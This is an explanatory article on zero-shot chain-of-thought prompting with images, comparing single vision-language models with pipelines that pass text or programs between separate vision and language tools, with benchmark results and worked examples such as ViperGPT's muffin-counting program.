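# Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting with images: single multimodal models and systems that chain separate vision and language tools

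## What step-by-step prompting is, and two ways to let a language model use an image

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it computes a probability for every possible next token, appends one, and repeats. The text a user gives it to continue is the prompt, and rewording the prompt can change how well the model does on a task without changing the model itself. Chain-of-thought prompting words the prompt so that the model writes intermediate reasoning steps, the chain of thought, before the answer. The zero-shot form adds only a general instruction after the question, most often "Let's think step by step".

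Researchers developed the technique on text, but many questions now come with a photograph, a chart or a diagram. Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text. They respond to the same instruction, but whether it helps is less obvious. A question about an image involves seeing as well as reasoning, and written steps might improve the reasoning but leave the seeing unchanged or make it worse. A system can use one network that takes in the image itself, or a separate vision model that describes the image in words to a language model that never receives it.

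### Worked examples and a trigger sentence

In the first version of the method, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few problems with step-by-step solutions before the real question. Prompts that include examples of the task are called few-shot prompts. With eight such examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. It scored 17.9% when the examples showed only the answers.

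The cost is that somebody has to write out steps for every new kind of task. Zero-shot prompts contain no examples, only the question and perhaps an instruction, and Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that one fixed sentence could stand in for the demonstrations. Their procedure calls the language model twice. Let f be the language model, q the question, t the trigger sentence ("Let's think step by step"), r the rationale (the steps the model writes for this particular question), s a second trigger that asks for the answer, and a the answer. Then:

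r = f(q, t)

a = f(q, t, r, s)

In the first call, the prompt consists of "Q:", the question, "A:" and the trigger sentence, and the model continues it with a rationale. The second call's prompt is the first prompt followed by the rationale and an answer trigger, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". A short script then extracts the first number from the reply, or the first capital letter if the question is multiple choice. Few-shot prompts need no second call because their examples already show the answer format. The rationale, r in the second line, is an input to the second call whether it is true or false.

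The trigger sentence raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith (arithmetic word problems that take several steps) and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. PaLM improved by similar amounts. Eight worked examples with steps still beat the trigger sentence, at 93.0% and 48.7%, but eight examples without steps reached only 33.8% and 15.6%, so the steps mattered more than the examples. Accuracy also depended on the trigger's wording. Of the sixteen openings Kojima and colleagues tried on MultiArith, "Let's think" gave 57.5%, while "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, slightly worse than no trigger. Small models gained little or nothing from the prompt.

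Step-by-step prompting also did not help with every kind of question. On two sets of easy arithmetic problems that need no chain of calculations, accuracy barely changed. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model wrote that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room and that a child's room is likely to be in a house, so it answered "house". Both statements were reasonable, but the expected answer was "child's room", which the model had given when it answered without steps.

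On StrategyQA, the other commonsense test, the score rose from 12.7% with direct answering to 54.8% with step-by-step prompting, mostly because of how the experiment asked for the direct answer. When Kojima and colleagues used the words "The answer is" in both conditions, direct answering scored 54.3% and step-by-step prompting 52.3%.

Later work on text has found the same split between calculation and common sense. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Written steps added 14.2 points on average in symbolic reasoning, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern, and the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) still relies on their analysis. These results are a reason to keep expectations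 modest for images. A question about a bar chart may well involve arithmetic, but a perception task, such as counting or locating objects, depends mainly on what is seen and often involves no calculation for the steps to carry out.

The StrategyQA figure was also an early instance of a problem that has since become harder to avoid. The measured gain from step-by-step prompting depends on what counts as direct answering, the baseline in which a model is asked for the answer alone. Many models reason in writing even then. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to prevent this. They prevented it by writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cutting the reply off at most 16 tokens later. On competition mathematics, Qwen4-Max with its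 reasoning mode off gained 2.7 points from step-by-step prompting over answers it had only been asked to keep short, and 16.0 points over answers cut off in this way.

The trigger sentence no longer has the effect it had in 2022. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) attributes the change to developers tuning models on large numbers of step-by-step solutions, which leads the models to write steps whether or not the prompt asks for them. According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. The open question for such models is whether written steps help, and researchers who want to measure that have to make an effort to prevent the models from writing them.

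### Image as vectors, image as text

A language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and does all later computation on these vectors. If another network can turn a picture into vectors of the same length, the language model can process them in the same sequence as the vectors for the text.

As *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, the usual first step is to cut the image into small squares, called patches, and turn each patch into a vector. A vision encoder then combines information across patches, so that each vector reflects its patch's surroundings as well as its own pixels. The vectors that represent the image inside the model are called visual tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, averages neighbouring patches until 256 vectors remain,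 and projects these to the same width as the language model's word vectors.

PaLM-E, a robotics model from Google (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023), accepts image vectors anywhere among the word vectors, so a prompt can begin with "Given", followed by a picture and then the question.

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write this design as a single formula for one answer. Extended to the two calls of step-by-step prompting, it becomes:

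r = f([P(E(I)); emb(q, t)])

a = f([P(E(I)); emb(q, t, r, s)])

Here I is the image, E the vision encoder, P the projector that converts the encoder's vectors to the right width, and emb the language model's table of word vectors. Square brackets with a semicolon mean that one sequence follows the other. The remaining letters are as before. A model built this way is an end-to-end model, a single network in which image features reach the language model as vectors rather than as a text description.

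The name describes only the route the image takes, not which parts were trained. Most current vision-language models are made by training the encoder and language model together, but Lee and colleagues trained only a 50-million-parameter projector and left the encoder and the 743-billion-parameter language model unchanged. They also found that the visual tokens barely resemble words when they enter the language model. The cosine similarity between the average image vector and the average word vector was 0.02 at the input and 0.91 by the 77th layer. A value of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated.

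A tool pipeline uses separate vision and language models that exchange text or program variables. In its simplest form a vision model g produces a text c about the image, and the language model works from that:

c = g(I)

r = f(c, q, t)

a = f(c, q, t, r, s)

In *Socratic Models*, Zeng, Attarian and colleagues (2022) built systems of this kind from existing models without further training. To caption a photograph, their vision model first picked the best-matching labels from fixed lists of places, objects, image types and numbers of people. A template turned the labels into sentences of the form "I think there might be a ...", and GPT-3 used these to write several candidate captions. The vision model then chose the one that best fitted the photograph.

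The two designs differ in where the image I appears. In the end-to-end formulas it appears in both lines, so the visual tokens are still available when the model writes its answer. In the pipeline it appears only inside g, so if two photographs produce the same text c, the language model cannot tell them apart, no matter how much step-by-step reasoning it does. Driess and colleagues criticized earlier robot planners on these grounds, arguing that text alone was not enough for many tasks in which the geometry of the scene matters.

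End-to-end models discard information too. Gemma 3, for example, averages sixteen patches into each visual token, which can erase small details. A pipeline can be built to lose less information by giving the vision model the question along with the image, or by having a language model write a program that calls several vision tools in turn. If a pipeline's answer is wrong, a person can also read the description c to see whether the error came from there.

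### Two mugs on a shelf

Suppose a photograph shows a blue mug and a white mug on a shelf. The blue mug is closer to the camera and covers part of the white one. The prompt is the question "Which mug is in front?" followed by "Let's think step by step."

In the pipeline, the vision model might produce the caption "two mugs on a shelf", which is accurate but doesn't show which mug is in front. The language model can correctly reason that a nearer object hides part of a farther one, so the mug with the unbroken outline must be in front. But it can't apply this reasoning, because the caption mentions neither the overlap nor the colours, so it has to guess or decline to answer. A better vision model, or one that had received the question, might have produced a caption with the necessary detail, such as "a blue mug partly covering a white mug". The omission is realistic, since Zeng and colleagues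 acknowledged that their own system often failed to capture spatial relationships between objects.

Adding description helps only if it includes the detail the task needs. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* by asking an end-to-end model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, to count objects of a given colour in generated scenes. They gave the model a written list of the objects and blocked its access to the visual tokens while it wrote its answer. Blocking did not reduce accuracy when the list included the colours, but when the colours were left out, it reduced accuracy at least about as much as it did with no list.

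The end-to-end model does not depend on a caption. Its visual tokens can encode the edge where the blue mug interrupts the white mug's outline, and it may well reply "blue" when asked for the answer alone. Asked to think step by step, it might write: "The white mug is lower in the picture. Objects lower in a picture are usually closer. So the white mug is in front." Either the first sentence is false, or it is true and the rule of thumb fails here. In both cases r now contains a false conclusion, and the second call computes the answer from r and the image. The image could in principle still lead the model to the right answer. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) found real cases with open models on this kind of question, where a model that was right when answering directly wrote a false spatial relation and then followed it.

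The pipeline can fail before reasoning starts, while the end-to-end model can fail during reasoning even though it had the information it needed. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would not distinguish these failures.

### Steps, accuracy and use of the image

People who say that step-by-step prompting "works" with images may mean any of three things, each of which needs a different test: that the model writes sensible steps about the picture, that the steps make its answers more accurate than direct answers, or that its answers depend on the picture at all.

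We can tell from a model's output that it produces steps about an image, which for the mugs means a few sentences about mugs, shelves and overlap. The output is weak evidence of anything more. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details in over 60% of cases, and nothing in the wording distinguished these descriptions from descriptions of real pictures. A model that had received no photograph could therefore produce a fluent account of the two mugs.

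Measuring the effect of the steps on accuracy requires comparing answers to many questions with and without them, and the earlier problem with direct answering applies here too. If the model writes out its reasoning in both conditions, the comparison will understate how much the steps contribute. Ariel and colleagues worked only with text, but their argument doesn't depend on the input being text.

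Testing whether the answer depends on the image requires removing or changing the image. In the mug example, one could use a second photograph with the white mug in front. A model that uses the image should change its answer. The pipeline with the caption "two mugs on a shelf" cannot do so, and an end-to-end model that relies on the sentence it wrote may not.

The effect of removing the image varies a great deal with the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues found that four frontier models kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy without images across six widely used benchmarks, but this ratio counts lucky guesses as retained accuracy. On six single-image tasks from BLINK, a test of visual perception, Lee and colleagues' model scored 50.9% with images and 41.7% without. It kept about four fifths of its accuracy, yet random guessing would have scored 41.9%. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level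 questions with images, the same model scored 56.8% with the image and 42.3% without. Guessing would have scored 12.2%, so the model could answer many of these questions from their text alone.

Other tests are much harder to answer without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models correctly answered 40 to 69% of the basic questions with the image and 5 to 9% without it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found both patterns within one benchmark, where some task scores hardly changed without images and others fell by as much as 60 points. A high score on an image benchmark therefore doesn't prove that the model used the image, though on some benchmarks it is good evidence.

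Step-by-step prompting can also make a model depend more on the image without making it more accurate. On counting questions about real photographs, Osaka and colleagues found that a zero-shot instruction to reason step by step made Qwen2.5-VL-32B no more accurate than direct answering. But when they cut off its access to the visual tokens after it had processed the question, the direct answers held up and the step-by-step answers got worse, because the model had been drawing on the image as it wrote its steps.

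## Systems that pass text between separate vision and language models

In early 2022 the leading language models took only text as input, so they could reason about a picture only if someone first put it into words. Socratic Models (Zeng et al., April 2022) turned this into a general method. It describes each system as a graph whose nodes are modules, such as pretrained models or outside services like web search, and whose edges are the text that one module passes to another. For each task, a person chooses the modules, sets their order and writes the templates that turn one module's output into the next one's prompt.

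### Captions from ranked labels

The vision model in most of these systems is CLIP, which cannot write. It only scores how well a piece of text matches an image, which is why the captioning chain has it choose from fixed lists of labels and then from GPT-3's drafts:

L = the labels that CLIP ranks highest for I

c1, ..., c20 = f(template filled in with L)

a = the draft among c1, ..., c20 that CLIP ranks highest for I

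Here f is GPT-3, and the labels limit the information it receives about the photograph. The labels give six options for the number of people, from "no people" to "many people", and none of them distinguishes four people from five.

This chain uses the image twice, while the simplest pipeline uses it once. In the last step, CLIP can reject a draft that doesn't fit the photograph, but it can't add a detail that no draft contains.

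Zeng and colleagues tested the Socratic Models chain on 100 photographs from COCO, a standard captioning dataset. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's phrases match those that people wrote for the same image. Socratic Models scored 44.5, compared with 18.0 for the best earlier zero-shot method. Adding three example captions to the prompt raised its score to 76.3. ClipCap, a model fine-tuned on COCO, scored 152.4. The sample is small, and ClipCap scored higher on it than on the full test set, where it scores 113.1, so the ranking of the systems is more reliable than the gaps between their scores.

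Some of the shortfall comes from style, since CIDEr gives a good caption a lower score if its wording is unusual. For a market stall with bananas, the system wrote "At the outdoor market, you can find everything from plantains to Japanese bananas", while ClipCap described a bunch of bananas on a table. But the captions also often left out details that a perception task may require, such as spatial relationships, the colour of a shirt or the expression on a face.

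A second experiment suggests that a good caption score may depend little on the image. Concadia is a set of pictures from Wikipedia articles, each with a caption that ties it to the article and a description of what it shows. Given the article's text and CLIP's labels for the image, GPT-3 scored 38.9 on captions, against 11.3 for a system trained on the task. Without the labels, GPT-3 scored 40.1. On descriptions, the labels raised its score slightly, from 20.6 to 22.6. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the captions may follow closely from the article text, or that some of the articles were in GPT-3's training data.

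### A day of video as a text log

In the paper's most ambitious demonstration, the system answers questions about a day of first-person video. For each frame it selects, CLIP ranks 365 kinds of place and 600 kinds of object, GPT-3 suggests what a person might be doing there, CLIP ranks the suggestions, and GPT-3 writes a one-sentence summary. The summaries, with their times, form a log. To answer a question, GPT-3 receives the log and then the question, which turns a video problem into reading comprehension. When asked why the camera wearer went to the front porch, the system answered that it was to receive a package, which the log records at 3:24 PM.

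GPT-3 can correct some of CLIP's mistakes when it summarizes CLIP's output. For one frame, CLIP's best guesses for the place were a nursing home, a landfill and a living room, and its guesses for the objects were wine, a wine glass and a woman. GPT-3 summarized this as enjoying a glass of wine with a friend or loved one. Because GPT-3 tends towards likely descriptions, it can also leave out something unlikely that really happened. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a purple unicorn, which might be someone in a Halloween costume.

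Other mistakes pass uncorrected from one model to the next. In one case, CLIP wrongly identified a hamster on a staircase. GPT-3 included the hamster in its summary, which went into the log, and when somebody asked "who did I interact with?" the answer was "woman, hamster". GPT-3 never receives the frame, so it couldn't check whether the hamster was there when answering the question. Omissions spread in the same way. If the system selects frames by searching for "chopping wood", the log leaves out the campfire that came afterwards, which was the reason for the chopping.

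Zeng and colleagues report no accuracy for these answers, which come from a single video. The demonstration shows that a text log can hold enough of a video for a language model to answer some questions about it. It doesn't show how often the answers are right, because somebody selected which questions to print. It also doesn't show that the intermediate steps were necessary, because nobody tried the same questions without them.

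Driess and colleagues, who presented PaLM-E a year later, credited Socratic Models with showing zero-shot chain of thought on multimodal data "with task-specific programs". The Socratic Models paper supports this only loosely. None of its prompts contains "Let's think step by step", which Kojima and colleagues published a month after Socratic Models first appeared. The nearest equivalent is "This is because:", which the system adds after GPT-3 has answered. In the porch example, GPT-3 explained that the wearer had seen a package and knew it was coming. The log includes the package but no sign that the wearer expected it. To explain another answer, five hours of television, GPT-3 counted about two hours spent watching a woman drink.

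Kojima's procedure puts the rationale before the answer, so the rationale can help produce it, unlike an explanation given afterwards. Zeng and colleagues mention chain-of-thought prompting in an appendix, as something to try in future. Their system does produce a series of intermediate texts about places, objects and activities before it answers. This series could be called a chain of thought, but a person fixed its order in advance and no general instruction elicited it.

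### Programs instead of fixed scripts

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, November 2022) introduced VisProg, a system in which GPT-3 writes a new sequence of operations for each question. A hand-written script, by contrast, handles one kind of task. Finding the colour of a curtain to the right of a mirror takes different operations from counting wine bottles, so someone would have to foresee both.

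GPT-3 receives example instructions with matching programs, then a new instruction, and writes a program for it without seeing the image. Each line of the program names a module, its inputs and a variable to hold the output. An interpreter runs the lines in order and stores each result for later lines to use. The 20 modules include an object locator, a face detector, an image generator, cropping functions and arithmetic. To find the colour of a curtain to the right of a mirror, the program locates the mirror, crops the image to the area on its right, and sends the crop to ViLT, a small model for answering questions about images, with a question about the curtain's colour. ViLT therefore receives a smaller image and an easier question than the user supplied. The variables can hold boxes and images as well as words, so less information has to be converted into text.

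On a sample of GQA, a set of questions about photographs that often take several steps to answer, ViLT alone scored 47.8%. VisProg scored 48.2% with one randomly chosen set of example programs, 50.0% with a set the researchers selected and extended by hand, and 50.5% when it took the most common answer from five runs with different examples. The gain over ViLT is small, and most of it depends on the choice of examples or on repeated runs. On NLVR2, where the task is to judge whether a statement about two photographs is true, VisProg scored 62.4%. Guessing would give about 50%, and a version of ViLT trained on the task scored 76.3%.

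Gupta and Kembhavi also tested VisProg on tasks that few single models of the time could attempt. One was to label people or objects using outside knowledge, for example the main characters of a television series. VisProg detects the faces, gets a list of characters from GPT-3 and uses CLIP to match names to faces. On 100 such instructions, its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 63.7%. On 107 image-editing instructions, such as replacing one object with another or hiding a face, 59.8% of the results were correct.

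The interpreter records every step's inputs and outputs, so a person can find out what went wrong. In one case, the locator had failed on the word "item" but succeeded with "kitchen appliance". After users reworded instructions in this way, the scores rose to 75.7% for labelling and 66.4% for editing. The users had already seen the failures on the same images, so these figures measure how useful the record is to a person more than they measure accuracy on new requests. In these records, the main weakness varied by task. Wrong programs were the largest source of error on GQA, affecting 16% of the samples examined, while on NLVR2 a better question-answering model could have added up to 24 points.

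VisProg's prompt for GQA opens with "Think step by step to answer the question." This is close to the zero-shot trigger, but example programs follow it. Gupta and Kembhavi report no run without the sentence, so its effect is unknown.

### Eight muffins and two children

In March 2023 Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, replaced VisProg's own small language with Python. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, receives a description of the available functions and the question q, and writes a program z. Python then runs the program on the image:

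z = π(q)

a = φ(I, z)

Here π stands for Codex and φ for the Python interpreter together with the vision models it calls. The first line doesn't include the image, so Codex has to plan without access to it.

One of the published examples is a photograph of children and muffins, with the question "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?" Codex wrote four lines inside a function:

| Line | What it does | Result |
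|---|---|---|
| `image_patch = ImagePatch(image)` | Makes the photograph available for searching and cropping | The whole image |
| `muffin_patches = image_patch.find("muffin")` | Runs an object detector and returns a crop for each muffin | A list of 8 crops |
| `kid_patches = image_patch.find("kid")` | Does the same for children | A list of 2 crops |
| `return str(len(muffin_patches) // len(kid_patches))` | Divides one count by the other and drops any remainder | 8 // 2 = 4, so "4" |

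Codex supplies the idea that "fair" means equal shares, the detector supplies the counts, and Python does the division without error.

If the detector misses one muffin, the list has seven entries, 7 // 2 gives 3, and the program returns "3". If it mistakes a doll for a third child, 8 // 3 gives 2. If it reports a ninth muffin, 9 // 2 is still 4, so the answer is right although the count is wrong. If it finds no children, the program tries to divide by zero and stops. Only this last mistake causes a visible failure, because the final line uses only the lengths of the two lists and cannot check whether either list matches the photograph.

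A program of this kind could handle the example of the two mugs, where the caption "two mugs on a shelf" was not enough. The prompt for one benchmark includes a worked program for "chair at the front", which finds all the chairs, estimates how far away each one is and returns the nearest. The same lines could be used for mugs, followed by a question about the colour of the nearest one. They might fail, because the box around the white mug also contains part of the blue mug, which would distort the estimate of the white mug's depth. Codex might instead write a program like another example in the function descriptions, which passes the entire question "What is in front of the horse?" to BLIP-2, an end-to-end vision-language model. Such a program has a single step and makes whatever mistakes BLIP-2 makes.

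Surís and colleagues tested ViperGPT on four kinds of task:

| Benchmark | ViperGPT | Best earlier zero-shot system | Best system trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO: locate an object from a description | 72.0 | 58.6 | 94.0 |
| RefCOCO+: the same, without spatial descriptions | 67.0 | 60.5 | 91.7 |
| GQA: questions in several steps | 48.1 | 44.7 | 72.1 |
| OK-VQA: questions that need outside knowledge | 51.9 | 50.6 | 58.8 |
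| NExT-QA: questions about video | 60.0 | none reported | 63.1 |

The RefCOCO figures measure the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes, as a percentage of the area the two boxes cover together. The other figures are accuracies. ViperGPT scored higher than every zero-shot system it was compared with but, on most tasks, well below systems trained on the benchmark. On a harder subset of NExT-QA, it also scored higher than the trained systems, with 56.4% against 47.8% on questions about causes.

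On GQA, ViperGPT was compared with BLIP-2, which is also one of the models it calls. Adding a program and several other models to BLIP-2 therefore raised the score by 3.4 points, though the figures don't separate the program's contribution from that of the added models. On RefCOCO, Surís and colleagues did test the components separately, making one function at a time return an uninformative value and measuring the drop in performance. The vision models and the ordinary Python operations mattered about equally.

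ViperGPT describes its programs for OK-VQA as a form of chain-of-thought reasoning. One question shows a toy and asks what the real version does in winter. An end-to-end model answered "ski". ViperGPT first asked BLIP-2 what the toy was, received "bear", and then asked GPT-3 what bears do in winter. The example program in the OK-VQA prompt also puts the original question directly to BLIP-2, then passes that answer and the one from the intermediate steps to a function that produces the final answer, so the OK-VQA score may partly reflect direct answering.

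### Who writes the examples

Surís and colleagues call ViperGPT zero-shot because they never trained it on images from the tasks. Neither ViperGPT nor VisProg is zero-shot in the prompting sense, because both include worked programs in the prompt. For VisProg, Gupta and Kembhavi wrote programs for 31 GQA questions and 16 NLVR2 statements. In *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers*, Stanic, Caelles and Tschannen (2024) object to calling ViperGPT zero-shot and count 10 to 16 examples per dataset. Writing such examples takes a skilled programmer, and some contain knowledge about the benchmark, such as that a description of clothing calls for a box around the person.

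They reran the published ViperGPT code and scored 60.5 on RefCOCO, compared with 72.0 in the original paper. OpenAI had withdrawn Codex by then, so they used GPT-3.5-turbo, which may explain some of the gap. Removing only the hand-written examples lowered the score by about 14 points to 46.7, below the 55.0 that Surís and colleagues reported for the object detector alone.

The rerun also turned up fallbacks in the code. If a program failed to return a box on RefCOCO, the system returned an average box, and if a program crashed on GQA, the system used BLIP-2's answer. These fallbacks are sensible engineering, but some of the reported score came from them rather than from the programs.

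Stanic and colleagues then tried to remove the need for a programmer to write examples. They ran the system without examples on 16 questions with known answers and put the programs that answered correctly into the prompt. They also supplied more convenient functions that sort and select by direction, because language models tended to confuse directions. For instance, when a question asked for the second person from the right, a model might sort people from left to right and take the second. On RefCOCO, with a different set of models from ViperGPT's, the new functions raised the score from 38.4 to 42.3, and the automatic examples raised it to 47.3. Retrying failed programs, with a more sensitive detector where necessary, raised it to 51.2. Starting again from scratch helped, but showing the language model its faulty code and the error message did not.

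The resulting pipeline needs 16 labelled answers instead of 16 hand-written programs. Its usefulness depends on the task. On RefCOCO, the full system scored far higher than the object detector alone, which scored 33.5. On GQA, the full system scored 33.4%, while its question-answering model scored 40.1% when given the questions directly. Stanic and colleagues also gave a language model the NExT-QA questions and the five possible answers without the video, and it chose correctly 53.3% of the time. A good score on NExT-QA, including ViperGPT's, is therefore weak evidence that a system can interpret video.

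Ge, Subramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Visual Programming*, kept the hand-written examples, six to eight per dataset, and changed how the language model builds a program. They added a function that takes an image and a smaller question. The function has the language model write a new program for that question, runs it and returns the result. The new program may call the function again. This method scored 1.0 to 4.5 points higher than their own rerun of ViperGPT on four benchmarks. Questions that used the function took about twice as long and cost about three times as much.

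Better planning could prevent only some of the errors. Ge and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from recursive programs on GQA and traced 52% to the vision models and 40% to errors of logic within or between programs.

Later systems check their programs before using their results. *Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a survey that now covers work up to June 2026, describes one system that runs unit tests on its visual programs and another that writes and tests its own functions. In *VisualCoding* (2026), a model writes a program for a whole family of questions during a training stage and revises it based on how it runs on labelled examples. The program is then frozen, and the system uses its answer on a new image only if the output passes checks on whether the program suits that input. People no longer write the programs, but the method requires labelled examples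 and knowledge of the task family beforehand, so it is further from zero-shot prompting.

### Program steps and written steps

A rationale and a program both break a question into steps. A step in a rationale can be any sentence, even a vague or false one, whereas a step in a program must be a call to an existing function or a piece of ordinary code, and it returns a definite object such as a number, a box or a crop. Gupta and Kembhavi point out that chain-of-thought prompting leaves one model both to write the steps and to carry them out, whereas in VisProg other modules carry them out. This makes the arithmetic exact, but a program can't express a judgement for which it has no function. It has to pass a question such as whether a room looks untidy to a question-answering model as a single step.

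Programs are easier to check than rationales. If a rationale says "there are eight muffins", a reader can't tell which eight things the model counted, or whether it counted at all. With ViperGPT, the reader can inspect the eight image crops it counted. The program also computes the answer from its intermediate values, so Surís and colleagues call it a "fully faithful" account of how the system reached its answer. A rationale is not guaranteed to be faithful, since the model may base its answer on something other than what it wrote.

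The claim holds only for the links between the steps. The program does not show why BLIP-2 called the toy a bear, and BLIP-2 is as opaque inside ViperGPT as it is alone. When a program crashes and a fallback supplies the answer instead, the program does not show how that answer was reached.

In a pipeline that begins with a caption, no step of the rationale can return to the image, whereas any line of a program can send the original photograph, or a crop of it, back to a vision model. But Codex writes the program before any vision model has processed the image, so the program can handle an unexpected result only if the code provides for it. Some of ViperGPT's example programs do this by passing the whole question to BLIP-2 when the detector finds nothing. Recursive programs postpone part of the planning until the system is running, but the language model still plans from the text of the smaller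 question. An end-to-end model needs no special provision for unexpected results, since it keeps its visual tokens throughout.

Ke and colleagues consider the planner's inability to see the image the main limit of this approach. In the next generation of systems they describe, a vision-language model that receives the image does the planning, and in later ones the model inspects images as part of its own reasoning. Good results on perception tasks do not always require tools. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026), which supplies models with the output of vision tools, notes that several of the best earlier scores on BLINK came from methods that used no tools.

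## First demonstrations in single models: KOSMOS-1 and PaLM-E

In early 2023, two papers reported that end-to-end models could write intermediate text about an image before answering, without worked examples. The February paper on KOSMOS-1, a small Microsoft model, reported a measured improvement on one task. The March paper on PaLM-E, Google's much larger robotics model, included a few sample answers but no measurements of the effect.

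### Film reviews drawn as images

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained KOSMOS-1 on text, captioned images and web pages that mix text and images. It has 1.6 billion parameters, about 1.3 billion of them in the language model, and uses CLIP as its vision encoder. The last stage of training taught it to follow instructions, using only text examples.

Huang and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting on Rendered SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews rendered as images. The model has to classify each opinion as positive or negative. When prompted to answer directly with "Question: what is the sentiment of the opinion? Answer:", KOSMOS-1 scored 67.1%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

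The other condition used two calls, as Kojima and colleagues had done with text. With the same letters as before, and t standing for the instruction "Introduce this picture in detail:", the procedure is:

r = f([P(E(I)); emb(t)])

a = f([P(E(I)); emb(r, q)])

Accuracy rose 5.8 points to 72.9%. Unlike in Kojima's procedure, the first line doesn't include the question q, so the model writes r without q as input. The instruction is also to write a description, with no mention of reasoning.

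Including the image in the second line is an assumption. Huang and colleagues say the second call takes the rationale and the question, but they don't say whether it also takes the image. Their template for direct answering doesn't mention the image either, although the model must have received it, so the lack of a mention doesn't show that the image was left out. If the second call did leave it out, KOSMOS-1 was in effect a captioning pipeline in which one model both described the image and answered from the description.

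### Better reading or better reasoning?

Each image contains only a sentence, so describing it in detail mostly means transcribing it. Once the words are available as text, deciding whether a short review is favourable usually takes a single judgement, and written steps add little on text-only tasks of that kind. KOSMOS-1 therefore most likely improved because it read the reviews better when it wrote them out first. Huang and colleagues similarly say that the intermediate text lets the model recognize the words in the image and infer the sentiment more accurately.

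Having the words as text also made a large difference in another experiment in the same paper. On WebSRC, a set of questions about web pages, KOSMOS-1 had an F1 score of 31.3 when it received both an image of the page and the page's text, and 10.6 when it received only the image. This is an extreme case, because Huang and colleagues trained the model on images of 224 by 224 pixels, and a whole web page is barely legible at that size. The text also came from the page itself, whereas in the film-review experiment the model had to rely on its own transcription, including any mistakes.

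The paper doesn't report two tests that would have helped to separate reading from reasoning. Giving KOSMOS-1 the same reviews as ordinary text would show how much accuracy it loses by reading them from images. Comparing a prompt that asks it only to copy out the words with one that asks for reasons would show whether anything beyond the transcription helps. The paper also reports no results for the two-call prompt on other tasks, though it tests the model on many. These include picture puzzles from an IQ test, in which the model must find the next item in a pattern. The puzzles seem a better test of reasoning, and KOSMOS-1 scored 22% on them when answering directly, against 17% for guessing.

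Much larger models still do worse when a problem is given as a picture of text. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) found that every model tested was less accurate on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, when the problems were images, and that recent models such as Gemini 3.6 Flash still have a pronounced gap on harder questions. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) attributes such gaps mainly to missing steps. It classified 5,245 errors and reports that models are far less likely to write out long reasoning when the input is an image. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of the mistakes with images and 11.1% with text, while the share of reasoning errors hardly changed. When writing more about a picture of text helps a recent model, it may therefore help for a different reason than it did with KOSMOS-1, which probably had trouble reading the words.

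### PaLM-E's step-by-step answers

PaLM-E's largest version has 562 billion parameters. Driess and colleagues built it by joining PaLM to a vision encoder with 22 billion parameters and training them on a mixture of data. Only 8.9% of the mixture was robot data. Most of the rest was web images with associated text, and questions and answers about images.

Little of this data resembles step-by-step reasoning about a photograph. Pete Florence, one of PaLM-E's authors, pointed out that answers in the large question-answering datasets are typically one to three words long. The robot data did include plans written as numbered steps, which may have influenced the format of PaLM-E's answers, but the ability to reason in writing probably came from PaLM. Kojima and colleagues had already shown that the trigger sentence worked on PaLM with text. Larger versions of PaLM-E seem to have kept more of that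 ability. Training on images and robot data reduced the smallest model's performance on language-generation tasks by 87.3%, compared with 3.9% for the largest. All the published examples of step-by-step answers come from the largest model.

The figure of examples in the March preprint includes five questions followed by "Let's think step by step":

| Image | Question | Content of PaLM-E's steps |
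|---|---|---|
| A street sign | Can I cycle down this street? | No entry; except bicycles; yes |
| A menu | What do two custom pizzas cost? | Two pizzas; 2 × $9.99; $19.98 |
| Basketball players | How many championship rings did the player on the left win? | He is Kobe Bryant; he won five |
| A basketball game | Which teams are playing, which won a championship last, when, and with which star? | New York Knicks and Boston Celtics; the Celtics; 2008; Paul Pierce |
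| Three photographs with times | What did I have for lunch, and when? | A sandwich; 12:45 pm |

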